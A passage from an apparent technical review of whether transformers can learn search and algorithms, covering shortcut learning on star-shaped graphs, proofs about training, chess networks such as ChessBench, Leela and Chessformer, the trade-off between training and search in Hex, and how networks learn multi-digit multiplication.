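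A variant called selection-inference divides each step into two. The network first selects a visited vertex that still has an unvisited neighbour, and then names such a neighbour. Four-layer networks again struggled as the graphs grew, and larger networks did no better on graphs of up to 45 vertices. They were good at selecting a vertex but poor at naming its neighbour. Naming the neighbour only requires looking up an edge from the chosen vertex to an unvisited one, so a lack of depth can hardly explain the failure.

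### The shortcut on star-shaped graphs

The usual way of training language models can itself stop a network from learning to search. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, demonstrated this on star-shaped graphs, where the network had to write out the whole path from the centre to the goal. Suppose the centre is vertex 5, and two branches lead away from it:

- 5 → 9 → 2 → 7
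- 5 → 4 → 8 → 3

If the goal is 3, the correct output is 5, 4, 8, 3. A person can find it easily by working backwards from the goal, because only one edge leads into each vertex.

During training, however, the network predicts each token from all the correct earlier tokens, a method called teacher forcing. It can predict 8 just by finding the edge that leaves 4, and 3 just by finding the edge that leaves 8, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues.

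Only the 4 requires planning. Once the network has learned the shortcut, the other tokens provide no training signal for planning, so it has to learn the entire backward search from this one token. A partly correct search predicts the token no better than a guess. If the search takes five steps and each step could be any of ten operations, there are 100,000 combinations to try, and the loss does not indicate which ones are close.

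The networks behaved as this account predicts. After training on 200,000 examples, they reproduced the training data perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they chose the right branch only about 1/d of the time, where d is the number of branches. When Bachmann and Nagarajan gave them a random neighbour of the centre as the first step, most of the networks followed that branch to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal. GPT-2 pretrained on ordinary text also failed, as did Mamba, which is not a transformer. The problem therefore comes from the training method and is not specific to transformers.

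This failure also differs from the commonly cited problem of small errors accumulating in long outputs. With an error rate of 1 per cent per token, a 200-token text has an 87 per cent chance of containing at least one error, but a program that checks the output could catch the error and go back. In the star graphs, the network has never learned which branch to choose, so a checker has no good plan to recover.

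Simple changes to the training can avoid the shortcut. When Bachmann and Nagarajan had networks write the path backwards, from the goal to the centre, even those trained from scratch learned the task. They also tried "teacherless" training, which replaces the correct earlier tokens with a meaningless symbol, so the network must work out the whole path from the graph. This succeeded on some of the easier graphs, but in most cases the network could not even fit its training data. Frydenlund (2024) also notes in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* that the method did not work consistently.

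In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) later found several milder changes that work with ordinary GPT-like networks. One is to hide or replace only some of the earlier tokens. Another is to train the network to rank all the remaining vertices of the path, nearest first, rather than predict only the next one. Without such changes, an eight-layer network failed even on graphs with nine vertices.

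According to Frydenlund, these methods work because they split the search into smaller tasks. If the 4 in the example is hidden, the network can predict the 8 only by looking one step back from the goal, which is part of finding the 4. Training that provides such intermediate tasks does not need to block the shortcut. This may also explain why Saparov and colleagues' networks learned star graphs, since their training data mixed short and long branches.

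Bachmann and Nagarajan had suggested, but did not test, that the problem might extend to tasks such as writing stories, where an author may have to plan a backstory before writing a conflict that appears earlier in the text. Frydenlund's results undermine this conjecture, because such small changes were enough to make the task learnable. The problem of size remains, since every method became less reliable with more or longer branches.

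### Proofs that training can succeed

Experiments can show that a particular run worked, but not why or whether it would work again. Three papers from 2026 prove that, under stated conditions, training leads heavily simplified networks to a search algorithm.

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, studied graphs whose edges have no direction. The network receives the full table of edges and has to determine, for every pair of vertices, whether a path connects them. In their simplified transformer, each layer multiplies three copies of the current table of connections, which triples the distance the table covers. A network with L layers can solve every graph in which no two connected vertices are more than 3^L edges apart, or 9 edges for two layers.

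Two-layer networks trained on random graphs with 20 vertices were nearly perfect on similar graphs. On graphs made of two separate chains of ten vertices, their accuracy fell to almost zero, even though no path in these graphs is longer than 9 edges. The networks had learned a shortcut that usually works on random graphs, predicting that two vertices are connected if both have many edges.

Ye and colleagues traced the shortcut to training graphs that exceed the limit. A two-layer network cannot link connected vertices more than 9 edges apart by following edges. It can reduce its loss on those pairs only through the shortcut, so gradient descent strengthens the shortcut. Disconnected graphs weaken it, because there the shortcut links vertices that have no path between them. When Ye and colleagues removed the graphs that were too hard, standard two-layer transformers also learned to handle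 the separate chains. A few hard graphs did no harm, but networks trained only on graphs well below the limit could not follow longer paths.

The proof assumes that no weight is negative, that the weights treat all vertices alike, and that the training graphs are random, with some of them disconnected. It also replaces the usual loss with one that is easier to analyse, and requires the shortcut's penalty on disconnected graphs to outweigh its reward on connected ones. The result does not obviously explain why Saparov and colleagues' networks had trouble at 31 vertices, since no path in such a graph has more than 30 edges and six layers of doubling would cover them all.

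In *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Yang, Huang and colleagues study a network that must find a goal in a tree it cannot see. At each step it receives only the name of its current position and whether that position is a dead end, a junction or the goal. It can move up or down one branch, and it gets a reward only if it finds the goal. They prove that reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make rewarded sequences of moves more likely, produces depth-first search without any examples to copy. One attention head learns to suppress branches the network has already tried, and another learns to make it turn back at dead ends.

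Training starts with trees that have one level of branches, then moves to trees with two. After the first stage, the network still fails on deeper trees because it hasn't learned to leave a junction after trying all its branches. After the second stage, it can search full trees of any depth up to a chosen maximum.

Much of this structure is in place before training. The design fixes most of the attention weights at zero, so that one head can compare only positions and the other only labels. The vectors for the names of positions and moves do not overlap, the goal is equally likely to be down any branch, and an attempt ends as soon as the network repeats a move. In the second stage, only the weights that suppress earlier moves keep changing.

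The proof's upper bound on the number of training steps grows as k^L, where k is the number of branches at each junction and L is the maximum depth, so the number needed could rise steeply. In Yang and colleagues' simulation with three branches, the second stage ran for 49,600 updates with 256 attempts each, or about 12.7 million attempts on trees with 13 positions. The simulation was not designed to find the smallest number of attempts that would be enough.

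*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proves a similar result for training on written examples of depth-first search. The graphs have directed edges and may contain loops, so the network must keep track of where it has been, using the text written so far as its memory. One attention head gives a high score to neighbours that do not yet appear in the text, and a second gives a lower score to the vertex the search came from. The network therefore moves to an unvisited neighbour if there is one and goes back otherwise.

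Two layers are enough for this method, but the first layer is fixed in advance and only copies information from the preceding token. In the second layer, training starts from carefully chosen values and adjusts only the weights that determine where each head attends. The training examples are all relabelled copies of one small graph, and the proof treats gradient descent as continuous rather than as a series of steps.

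Within these limits, the network learns the general rule. In a test on 300 random graphs with 16 vertices, it eventually chose a correct move in all 64,325 situations. The theorem guarantees that the error shrinks as training continues, but it contains a constant that depends on the number of vertices in an unspecified way. It therefore doesn't show whether larger graphs become impractical to learn, which was the difficulty in Saparov and colleagues' version of the task.

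Ma and Sojoudi also show that a network with k layers, for k of at least 3, can check before each move whether a neighbour leads to the goal within a total of 1 + 2^(k−3) edges, which is 33 edges for eight layers. This result concerns expressivity only. The proof about training covers the two-layer network, which looks no further than the next vertex, and the evidence that gradient descent can find deeper lookahead still comes from experiments on small graphs.

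## Replacing search with a trained network in chess

The networks in the graph experiments had to discover a search procedure during training. A developer can avoid this by having an ordinary program search in advance and training a network to predict the results. Researchers call this amortised search because the search computation is done once and spread over every later use of the network. Chess suits this method well because programs that search play far better than people and can supply plenty of good answers for training. Chess also prevents a network from relying on memorised answers, because almost every game soon reaches a position that nobody has played before.

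### ChessBench

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a data set called ChessBench to test the limits of the method. Its positions, about 530 million in total, come from 10 million games that people played on the website Lichess. For each legal move in each position, the chess program Stockfish 16 searched for 50 milliseconds and estimated the player's chance of winning, which produced 15.3 billion labelled moves. Run one after another, the searches would have taken about 8,864 days.

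Stockfish gives its estimates in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Ruoss and colleagues converted them with the formula

win % = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 × centipawns))

so an advantage of one pawn becomes a 59 per cent chance of winning, and three pawns become 75 per cent. They then divided the range from 0 to 100 per cent into 128 equal bins.

The transformer receives a position and one possible move, and gives a probability for each bin. If it puts 70 per cent on bins near 60 and 30 per cent on bins near 40, the move's expected value is about 54. To choose a move, the player runs the network once for every legal move, usually about 30 times, and takes the one with the highest expected value. The player doesn't search through the opponent's replies, so the network can only account for them within its forward pass.

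The largest network had 270 million parameters and 16 layers. It solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles, counting a puzzle as solved only if every move was right. The training data contained 1.33 per cent of the puzzles' starting positions, so memorization cannot explain the result. In blitz games on Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs.

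Chess ratings usually follow the Elo system, in which only differences between players have a meaning. A player who is d points ahead should score, on average,

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, with half a point for a draw. This is 64 per cent for a lead of 100 points and 91 per cent for 400. The transformer's two ratings are almost 600 points apart, and Ruoss and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. People often resign lost games, whereas bots play on and give the transformer a chance to spoil its win. Most people on Lichess rarely play bots, so the two groups' ratings may not be on the same scale. And the transformer makes occasional tactical mistakes, which bots may punish more reliably.

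Ruoss and colleagues also varied the number of layers in a smaller network while keeping the parameter count fixed. Accuracy on puzzles was 54.7 per cent with two layers, 40.5 with four, 79.5 with eight, 81.3 with sixteen and 79.5 with thirty-two. Very shallow networks clearly did worse, but at this size performance does not seem to be limited by having only sixteen layers.

### How much search adds

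In a separate tournament, each pair of programs played 400 games. Ruoss and colleagues set the rating scale by assigning their transformer 2299, its rating against bots. The other programs included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source program built on the same principles. A policy player picks the move to which its network assigns the highest probability. A value player uses its network to evaluate the position after each legal move, then picks the move that leads to the best position.

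| Program | Search during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270-million-parameter transformer | No | 2299 | 95.4 |
| AlphaZero, value player | No | 1992 | 82.0 |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2470 | 95.6 |
| Leela, policy player | No | 2292 | 88.6 |
| Leela, value player | No | 2418 | 95.9 |
| Leela, 400 simulations | Yes | 2858 | 99.6 |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8 |
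| Stockfish, 1.5 seconds per position | Yes | 2935 | 100.0 |

The transformer is 559 points behind Leela with search. Even without search, Leela's value player is 119 points ahead of the transformer. Adding 400 MCTS simulations to the same network provides the other 440 points, which correspond to an expected score of about 93 per cent against the version without search. AlphaZero gains 478 points in the same way. The simulations require up to 400 network evaluations per move, roughly 13 times as many as the 30 or so that the value player needs.

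The two versions of Stockfish spend about the same total time on an average position. One divides the time equally among the legal moves, while the other can concentrate on the moves that matter and is 224 points stronger. A large part of the benefit of search therefore comes from deciding which moves to spend time on.

The transformer is also rated 412 points below the version of Stockfish that labelled its training data. These results show that a network of this size, run once per legal move, does not match the strength that a few hundred simulations add. Ratings rose with network size, from 2025 at 9 million parameters to 2259 at 136 million and 2299 at 270 million, but Ruoss and colleagues think it is unclear whether an even larger network would close the gap. The tournament is good evidence for claim (d), that the network needs more resources to reach the same strength, but not for claim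 (a), that no set of weights would be enough.

Small differences in the table deserve little weight. Leela and AlphaZero learned from self-play games, whereas the transformer learned from Stockfish's labels. Most of the other programs also receive the history of the game. The transformer receives only the current position, so it cannot detect when a position is about to occur for the third time, which allows a draw. *Mixture of Masters* (Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues, 2026) compares its small chess models only with others of the same design, because programs that differ in inputs, training signals or search cannot be compared on equal terms.

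The transformer also relied on search in some positions. Its training labels gave every forced checkmate the same value of 100 per cent, so in a won position it could keep switching between winning plans without finishing the game. When its five best moves were all above 99 per cent, the program therefore used Stockfish to confirm this and choose among them.

### A transformer designed for chess

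*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) showed that a network could play better than this with far less computation. Its design, Chessformer, treats each of the 64 squares as a token and learns separate numbers for the relation between each pair of squares. Nearby words tend to matter most in ordinary text, but nearby squares do not always matter most in chess. For example, a bishop on a1 may attack h8 in the opposite corner but not b1 next to it.

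With the change, a network with 6 million parameters predicted moves with 59.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 57.4 per cent for a version that only labelled each square with its own position. Doubling the size of the network would have added about 1.5 percentage points.

The largest Chessformer, with 243 million parameters, played 1,000 games as a policy player and 1,000 as a value player against Ruoss and colleagues' transformer. With the opponent's rating again fixed at 2299, the policy player reached a rating of 2347 and the value player 2385. The policy player used 12.8 billion arithmetic operations per move, and its opponent used 427 billion. Most of this thirtyfold difference comes from the policy player running its network once to choose a move, while its opponent runs once for each legal move, since a single pass through Chessformer still takes more than half as many operations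 as a single pass through the opponent.

The saving also applies only to play, because training relied on an enormous amount of search by another program. Monroe and Chalmers trained their network on 500 million games that an earlier Leela network had played against itself, searching 600 positions before each move.

A trained network can sometimes correctly evaluate a position that search misjudges. In one computer tournament, Leela reached a fortress, a defensive set-up that the stronger side cannot break. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and still gave itself an advantage equivalent to seven pawns. In a single pass, the largest Chessformer gave the only drawing move a probability of 92.8 per cent and rated a draw the most likely result, which is how the game ended.

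Developers have mostly used such networks to improve search rather than to replace it. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that the design added more than 100 points to Leela's playing strength when it uses search, and that some of the resulting versions beat Stockfish in leading computer tournaments.

### Look-ahead inside Leela's network

A network that plays well without search might rely on a large collection of rules of thumb, or it might work through future moves internally. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for evidence of the second in Leela's policy network. They studied a T82 network, which they describe as a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. Ruoss and colleagues had called Leela's T82 network convolutional, a different design, but Jenner and colleagues had access to the network's details.

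The puzzles have solutions of at least three moves, counting each player's moves separately. In one example, White puts a knight on g6, Black captures it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate with a rook on h4. To choose the first move by looking ahead, the network must somehow represent the rook's move before it moves the knight.

Jenner and colleagues tested this by making a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, that changed Leela's top move but had little effect on a weaker network. They ran both positions through Leela and copied the internal numbers for one square in one layer from the altered run into the original run. If Leela's answer got worse, Leela had been using information stored at that square. Replacing the numbers at the third move's destination (h4 in the example) in the tenth layer lowered the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough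 to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13. Among squares not directly involved in the first move, the third move or the alteration, the square with the largest effect in each puzzle lowered the log odds by an average of 0.55.

They also found an attention head that often passes information from the third move's destination square to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, removing this single connection, one of about 1.5 million attention weights, had an effect equivalent to lowering a probability from 50 per cent to 18 per cent or less. They then trained a simple predictor to read the third move from the network's internal numbers. It identified the destination square with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent on a copy of the network with random weights.

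The 92 per cent figure applies to carefully selected positions. From 900,000 puzzles, Jenner and colleagues kept the 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. They did not reconstruct the network's algorithm, and they examined only one line of play per puzzle, so they did not establish that the network compares alternatives, as a search would. Cruz (2025) extended the work in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and found evidence that Leela processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead and about more than one line of play. The extent of this look-ahead varies greatly with the position.

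*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* reports that a network's learned priors, its general expectations about which moves are good, can override look-ahead in the final choice of move. The 2025 paper suggests that transformers trained on Stockfish's evaluations may have the same weakness. Byrnes doubted that training would ever find a procedure like MCTS, and none of this work has found MCTS inside a network. But the work does show that training can produce some look-ahead in a complicated game.

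### Exchanging training for search

If training can give a network some of the benefit of search, a developer can choose between using computation for training and using it during play. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured this trade-off in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect their own pair of opposite sides of the board. Jones used the AlphaZero method to train about 200 networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, and saved copies at different stages of training. Jones then measured how strongly selected copies played on the largest board with search trees of 1 to 512 positions.

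For equal strength, each tenfold increase in training computation replaced about fifteenfold computation during play. This continued until the search tree contained only one position, when there was no search left to replace. At that rate, replacing a 512-position search takes about 200 times as much training, because

log 512 / log 15 ≈ 2.3, and 10^2.3 ≈ 200

The result falls within Branwen's guess of ten to a thousand times for doing without search in MuZero, but it comes from a much simpler game.

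Jones had thought that play required much less computation than training, and was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. Jones's explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network's choices in every position it may meet. But the benefit of training lasts, so a developer who expects the network to make a great many moves may save money by training it for longer, while one who needs only a few good moves will do better to search.

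Harder games also need more training. In Jones's experiments with Hex, adding a row and a column to the board multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by about seven, so a 9 × 9 board needed roughly 2,400 times as much as a 5 × 5 board. The growth was smooth, with no board size at which the method suddenly stopped working, but Jones warned that this smoothness might be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that Neumann and Gros found a similar relation between strength and training computation in Connect Four and Pentago. The trade-off between training and search is less certain because Jones measured it only in Hex.

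### Language models that search

A language model can also use search during play. Either an ordinary program controls the search, or the model writes the search out as text. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) tried both in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*. Their main model had 2.7 billion parameters and the same architecture as Google's Gemini models, but they trained it only on text about board games. Given a position and a move, it can write out the new position, list the legal moves with an estimated value for each, and name the best one.

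In the external version, an MCTS program decides which positions to examine, and the model replaces the game engine by working out the position after each move, listing the legal moves and detecting the end of the game. If the model's output does not follow the required format, the program gives that branch a value of minus infinity and avoids it. Schultz and colleagues report grandmaster-level chess with about 100 to 1,000 moves considered per decision, compared with about 10,000 simulations for AlphaZero.

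In the internal version, the model carries out the whole search in its own output. To train it, Schultz and colleagues built search trees with values from game engines and converted them into text, branch by branch. The trained model can write out possible moves and replies, evaluate the final positions, and carry the results back to the first move. In one example, the model chose a wrong move without searching, but found the only winning move after writing out a search with three candidate moves.

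The model's strength improved steadily as it searched more, but the text of the search tree grows quickly. The training trees were one to three moves deep, with two to five moves at each position. A three-level tree has 84 positions below the root with four choices at each level, and 155 with five. Schultz and colleagues had to leave out the 155-position trees because their text was too long for the model's input.

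The internal version shows that a transformer can learn to carry out a tree search without an outside controller, as long as it can write down intermediate results. The training data came from engines that already used search, so the experiment does not show that a model would discover the method by itself.

### General-purpose language models

Models not built for chess were much weaker until recently. In Ruoss and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct was rated 1755 against bots. *LLM CHESS* (2025) tested more than 50 language models by letting them choose actions in a conversation, and its results varied widely with wording and format. OpenAI's o3, on its low reasoning setting, reached only 758 against chess engines.

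The latest ratings come from *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, October 2026). With high reasoning effort, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 2201, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna reached 2071 and 1822. The median grandmaster has a Lichess blitz rating of 2730. The models appear to have played without tools, because the prompt gave the current and earlier positions and asked for an analysis and a move, but did not mention a chess engine or the ability to run code. Bhaskar and colleagues do not explicitly say that tools were unavailable.

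Each model played only 32 games, partly because a game with GPT-5.6 Sol often cost more than $15. A rating from so few games can easily be wrong by 100 points, so the order of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol is uncertain. The scale and format also differ from those of *LLM CHESS*, so the difference between 758 and 2201 is not a reliable measure of progress.

Bhaskar and colleagues also built QUEEN, a chess model with about 4 billion parameters that explains its moves. It connects a small language model to one of Leela's networks, which supplies its internal representation of the position. Training then follows a loop similar to AlphaZero's. QUEEN explains a position and analyses the position after each of three promising moves, and a second language model combines these analyses into a better explanation of the first position. Stockfish helps filter out mistakes, and QUEEN trains on the remaining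 explanations. Seven rounds of this loop raised its rating from 1782 to 2697.

The improvement depended heavily on Leela's network. When Bhaskar and colleagues replaced it with a written list of the pieces, the model's rating before the seven rounds was 514 instead of 1782. Even the finished model often makes errors in its analysis. On 1,000 tactical puzzles, its first move was sound 91.6 per cent of the time, but only 68.8 per cent of its predicted lines were free of mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 82.5 and 66.9 per cent on the same measures.

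Puzzle scores can also be a misleading guide to how well a model plays. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained KinGPT, a model with only 25 million parameters, solely to give the best move for a position. On 20 types of puzzle, it found the right first move 70.3 per cent of the time. C1-4B, a chess-trained language model 160 times its size, scored 53.6 per cent on a different sample of puzzles, but lost all 32 of its games in Bhaskar and colleagues' test.

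Tang also found that a version of KinGPT trained on puzzles gave legal moves in 98.5 per cent of test positions, while one trained on games between versions of Stockfish did so in 28.3 per cent. Tang attributes this mainly to the kind of position, but the amount of data may explain much of the difference, because the puzzle-trained version had about 13.3 million training positions and the other had fewer than 55,000.

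Adding the number of moves to checkmate to the prompt raised one general language model's share of legal moves from 5.5 to 20 per cent but lowered another's from 19.3 to 3.1 per cent. When Stockfish checked the second model's answers and listed legal alternatives, and the model had up to ten attempts, it found a legal move in 95.3 per cent of positions and a correct one in 21.2 per cent, compared with 1.2 per cent unaided. Most of that improvement came from the checker, since ten different random guesses among 30 legal moves, one of them correct, would succeed a third of the time.

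## Learning multi-digit multiplication

Multiplication is a cleaner test of training than chess. It is a common example of a task transformers do badly, but there is no strong theoretical reason for them to fail at it, since it has a short, exact method and constant-depth threshold circuits can compute it.

### Columns and carries

Label the digits of the two numbers a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on, and b₀, b₁, b₂ and so on, starting with the ones digit of each. The product aᵢ × bⱼ belongs in column i + j, so the total for column k is

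sₖ = the sum of aᵢ × bⱼ over all pairs with i + j = k

Each column also receives a carry from the one below, which gives

running sum in column k = sₖ + carry from column k − 1

The last digit of the running sum is the answer's digit in that column, and the remaining digits are the carry into the next column. The calculation for 4,726 × 3,859 is as follows.

| Column | Products | sₖ | Carry in | Running sum | Digit |
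|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6×9 | 54 | 0 | 54 | 4 |
| 1 | 6×5 + 2×9 | 48 | 5 | 53 | 3 |
| 2 | 6×8 + 2×5 + 7×9 | 121 | 5 | 126 | 6 |
| 3 | 6×3 + 2×8 + 7×5 + 4×9 | 105 | 12 | 117 | 7 |
| 4 | 2×3 + 7×8 + 4×5 | 82 | 11 | 93 | 3 |
| 5 | 7×3 + 4×8 | 53 | 9 | 62 | 2 |
| 6 | 4×3 | 12 | 6 | 18 | 8 |
| 7 | – | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Read from the bottom row up, the answer is 18,237,634.

The first and last digits of the product are easy to find. The last digit depends only on the 6 and the 9. The first digit formally depends on all sixteen digit products, because a carry can travel all the way up, but a rough estimate is enough to find it. A number in the four thousands times a number in the three thousands lies between 12 million and 20 million, so the first digit must be 1.

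The middle digits have no such shortcut. Changing 4,726 to 4,727 gives 18,241,493, which differs from the original product in all of its last five digits. Changing it to 5,726 instead gives 22,096,634, which differs in the first five. Only the two middle digits, in columns 3 and 4, change both times. To get column 3 right, a network has to combine ten products that involve all eight input digits.

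### GPT-4 and a fine-tuned GPT-3

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) reported in *Faith and Fate* that ChatGPT got 55 per cent of products of two three-digit numbers right, and GPT-4 59 per cent. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) reported lower accuracy for GPT-4 in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*. On 100 problems of each size, it got 43 per cent right with three-digit numbers, 13 per cent with four-digit numbers and 5 per cent with five-digit numbers.

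Dziri and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3, training it further on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. The model became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but failed on larger ones. Training it for much longer, at a cost of $50,000, didn't help.

Dziri and colleagues measured how much knowing certain input digits reduces the uncertainty about an output digit. The last digits of the two numbers completely determine the last digit of the product, and the first digits provide a lot of information about its first digit. The models had learned both patterns. The researchers concluded that transformers mostly match fragments of calculations from their training data instead of learning a procedure. Their experiment shows that GPT-3 had not learned a method that works for numbers of any length, but it doesn't establish whether the network or its training was the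 cause.

### Same architecture, different training

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by comparing networks with the same architecture. Each network had two layers with four attention heads and was trained from random weights on the same 80,800 products of four-digit numbers. All numbers were written with the ones digit first, so that each carry went to the next digit to be written.

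One network was trained only on problems and answers, which Bai and colleagues call standard fine-tuning. It gave the exact product less than 1 per cent of the time, although on average it got about six and a half of the eight digits right (81 per cent). It did no better on its training problems, so it had not fit the data. Increasing the training from 13 passes through the data to 60 made no difference. A network with 12 layers and eight heads also scored below 1 per cent.

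The other network got all 1,000 test problems right. Its training used implicit chain of thought, in which a model first learns from written steps and then learns to do without them. Deng, Prasad and colleagues introduced the idea in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), where one network learned to predict the internal numbers of another that wrote its steps out. Bai and colleagues used a simpler version from *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024), which removes the written steps gradually. For 12 × 34, the training text might shrink like this:

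- 12 × 34 = 48 + 360 = 408
- 12 × 34 = 360 = 408
- 12 × 34 = 408

Bai and colleagues removed another eight tokens from the left of the working with each pass through the data. By the end, the network wrote only the answer, using one forward pass per digit.

### Storing and retrieving products

Bai and colleagues partly worked out how the successful network multiplies. In the first layer, an attention head at a given position typically attends to just two digits, one from each number. It produces a weighted mixture of the two digits' vectors, which identifies the pair and therefore its product. The network stores this mixture at that position, and the second layer retrieves it later.

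In the example above, the hundreds digit depends on 7×9, 2×5 and 6×8, plus the carry from the tens column. The first layer stores the pair 7 and 9 at the position of the 9. At the position of the 8, one head stores 2 and 5, and another stores 6 and 8. The pairs 2 and 9, and 6 and 5, which help determine the carry, are stored at the position of the answer's ones digit. When the network predicts the hundreds digit, heads in the second layer attend to these positions and retrieve the pairs. Bai and colleagues were less sure how it obtains 6×9, which has only a small effect on this digit.

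Two tests support this account. First, Bai and colleagues replaced one input digit at a time and recorded which answer digits this affected. In the successful network, the change affected the middle digits that depend on that input digit, but some of these links were missing in the other network. Second, they trained a linear predictor to read the running sum from the second layer, and it was much more accurate on the successful network.

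The losses for individual digits show that, under ordinary training, the network quickly learned the ones, tens and top digits, and later the hundreds digit. It never learned the other four, in columns 3 to 6. After the network learned the hundreds digit, only these four still had errors to correct, but gradient descent found no small change to the weights that would reduce those errors.

Bai and colleagues then tried a different remedy, with no written steps at all. They attached a linear predictor to two heads in the second layer and trained it to output the running sum for each column, such as 117 for column 3 in the example. The network now had to reduce

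total loss = usual loss + λ × average squared error in the running sums

where λ is a constant that sets the weight of the second term. With this change, the two-layer network reached 99 per cent accuracy. It learned the outer digits first and worked inwards.

A model that writes out its working can also fail at the running sum. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a small model that found all six partial products of 983 × 43, but then had to add them in a single step. It wrote 43,992 instead of 42,269.

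### What the comparison proves

The comparison refutes claim (a) for four-digit products, since a two-layer transformer can represent the solution. It also shows that the usual training can miss a solution that the same network can represent, which is claim (b). The successful network had the same architecture as the failed one. This contradicts a University of Chicago news article, *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, which attributes the failure to the lack of an architecture that can store and retrieve intermediate results.

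Both remedies rely on intermediate results that an ordinary program can calculate in advance, so they would be harder to apply to a problem whose intermediate steps nobody knows.

It is less certain that ordinary training always fails. Qiu and colleagues trained transformers to multiply five-digit numbers and got these percentage accuracies on 10,000 new problems.

| Network | Answer only, top digit first | Answer only, ones digit first | Written steps, top digit first | Written steps, ones digit first |
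|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 0.0 | 0.0 | 80.2 | 99.6 |
| Several layers | 79.1 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 100 |

The 99.9 per cent figure is hard to reconcile with Bai and colleagues' statement that larger networks do not help. Their 12-layer network also wrote the ones digit first, yet it failed on shorter numbers. The two experiments differed in several ways, including the training data and the size of each training step, and neither shows which difference explains the conflicting results. If Qiu and colleagues' result holds up, it refutes claim (b) for ordinary training on five-digit products, and the failure that Bai and colleagues found is specific to their training setup.

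Bai and colleagues also mention a 2-billion-parameter model that reached 95 per cent. This is weaker evidence about ordinary training, because Qiu and colleagues say the model learned step by step.

### Which digits come first

When multiplying five-digit numbers, Qiu and colleagues' one-layer network got the ones digit right every time and the top digit right 91.3 per cent of the time. It got each of the six middle digits right only 9.5 to 13.4 per cent of the time, about as often as random guessing would.

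The difficulty comes from overlapping partial products. The same network got 85.3 per cent of answers right when the second number had only one digit, but 16.8 per cent when that number had two non-zero digits at opposite ends, as in 30,007. Most of the errors were in the two columns where the partial products overlap.

In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation for the order in which transformers learn digits. They trained a six-layer network to multiply numbers of up to 40 digits by a single digit, and it learned the outermost digits first and the middle digits last. When they trained it to add four numbers below 1,000, it learned the thousands digit first and then worked down to the ones digit, the reverse of the order people use. Having the network write the ones digit first did not change this order, and it slowed training.

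Their explanation is that the network first learns whatever correlates most directly with the answer. A large hundreds digit in any of the four numbers makes a large thousands digit in the sum more likely, so the network can improve its predictions before it knows how to add. It can't do this for the ones digit, because even knowing three of the four ones digits doesn't help predict the ones digit of the sum.

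Information about carries can help a network start learning the digits of an answer. For example, if one of two numbers being added ends in 9 and the ones column passes no carry to the tens column, the sum must also end in 9. Zhao and colleagues suggest that once the network has learned something about the carries from the higher digits, it can start to learn the lower digits.

To test this, they replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random digit from 0 to 3. The network then failed to learn the lower digits, even after hundreds of thousands of training steps. Accuracy on the lower digits also stayed at chance when the training answers were correct but errors in the thousands digit didn't count towards the loss, so noise from the random digits alone does not explain the failure.

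The top-down order appeared in networks with 20 million and 100 million parameters, and in a pretrained model with 1 billion. It does not apply to all addition, since Qiu and colleagues' one-layer network learned the ones digit first when adding two five-digit numbers. For multiplication by a single digit, both groups found that networks learn the first and last digits before the middle ones.

Zhao and colleagues did not study products of two long numbers, but their account would also explain the stall in Bai and colleagues' experiment. A middle digit of the product correlates only weakly with any single input digit, and a network gains little from a partly correct calculation. Training on star-shaped graphs failed for a similar reason.

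### The dispute over long-range dependency

Bai and colleagues attribute the failure to long-range dependencies, meaning that a middle digit of the answer depends on input digits far away in the text. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that the dependency comes from how researchers lay out the problem, not from multiplication itself.

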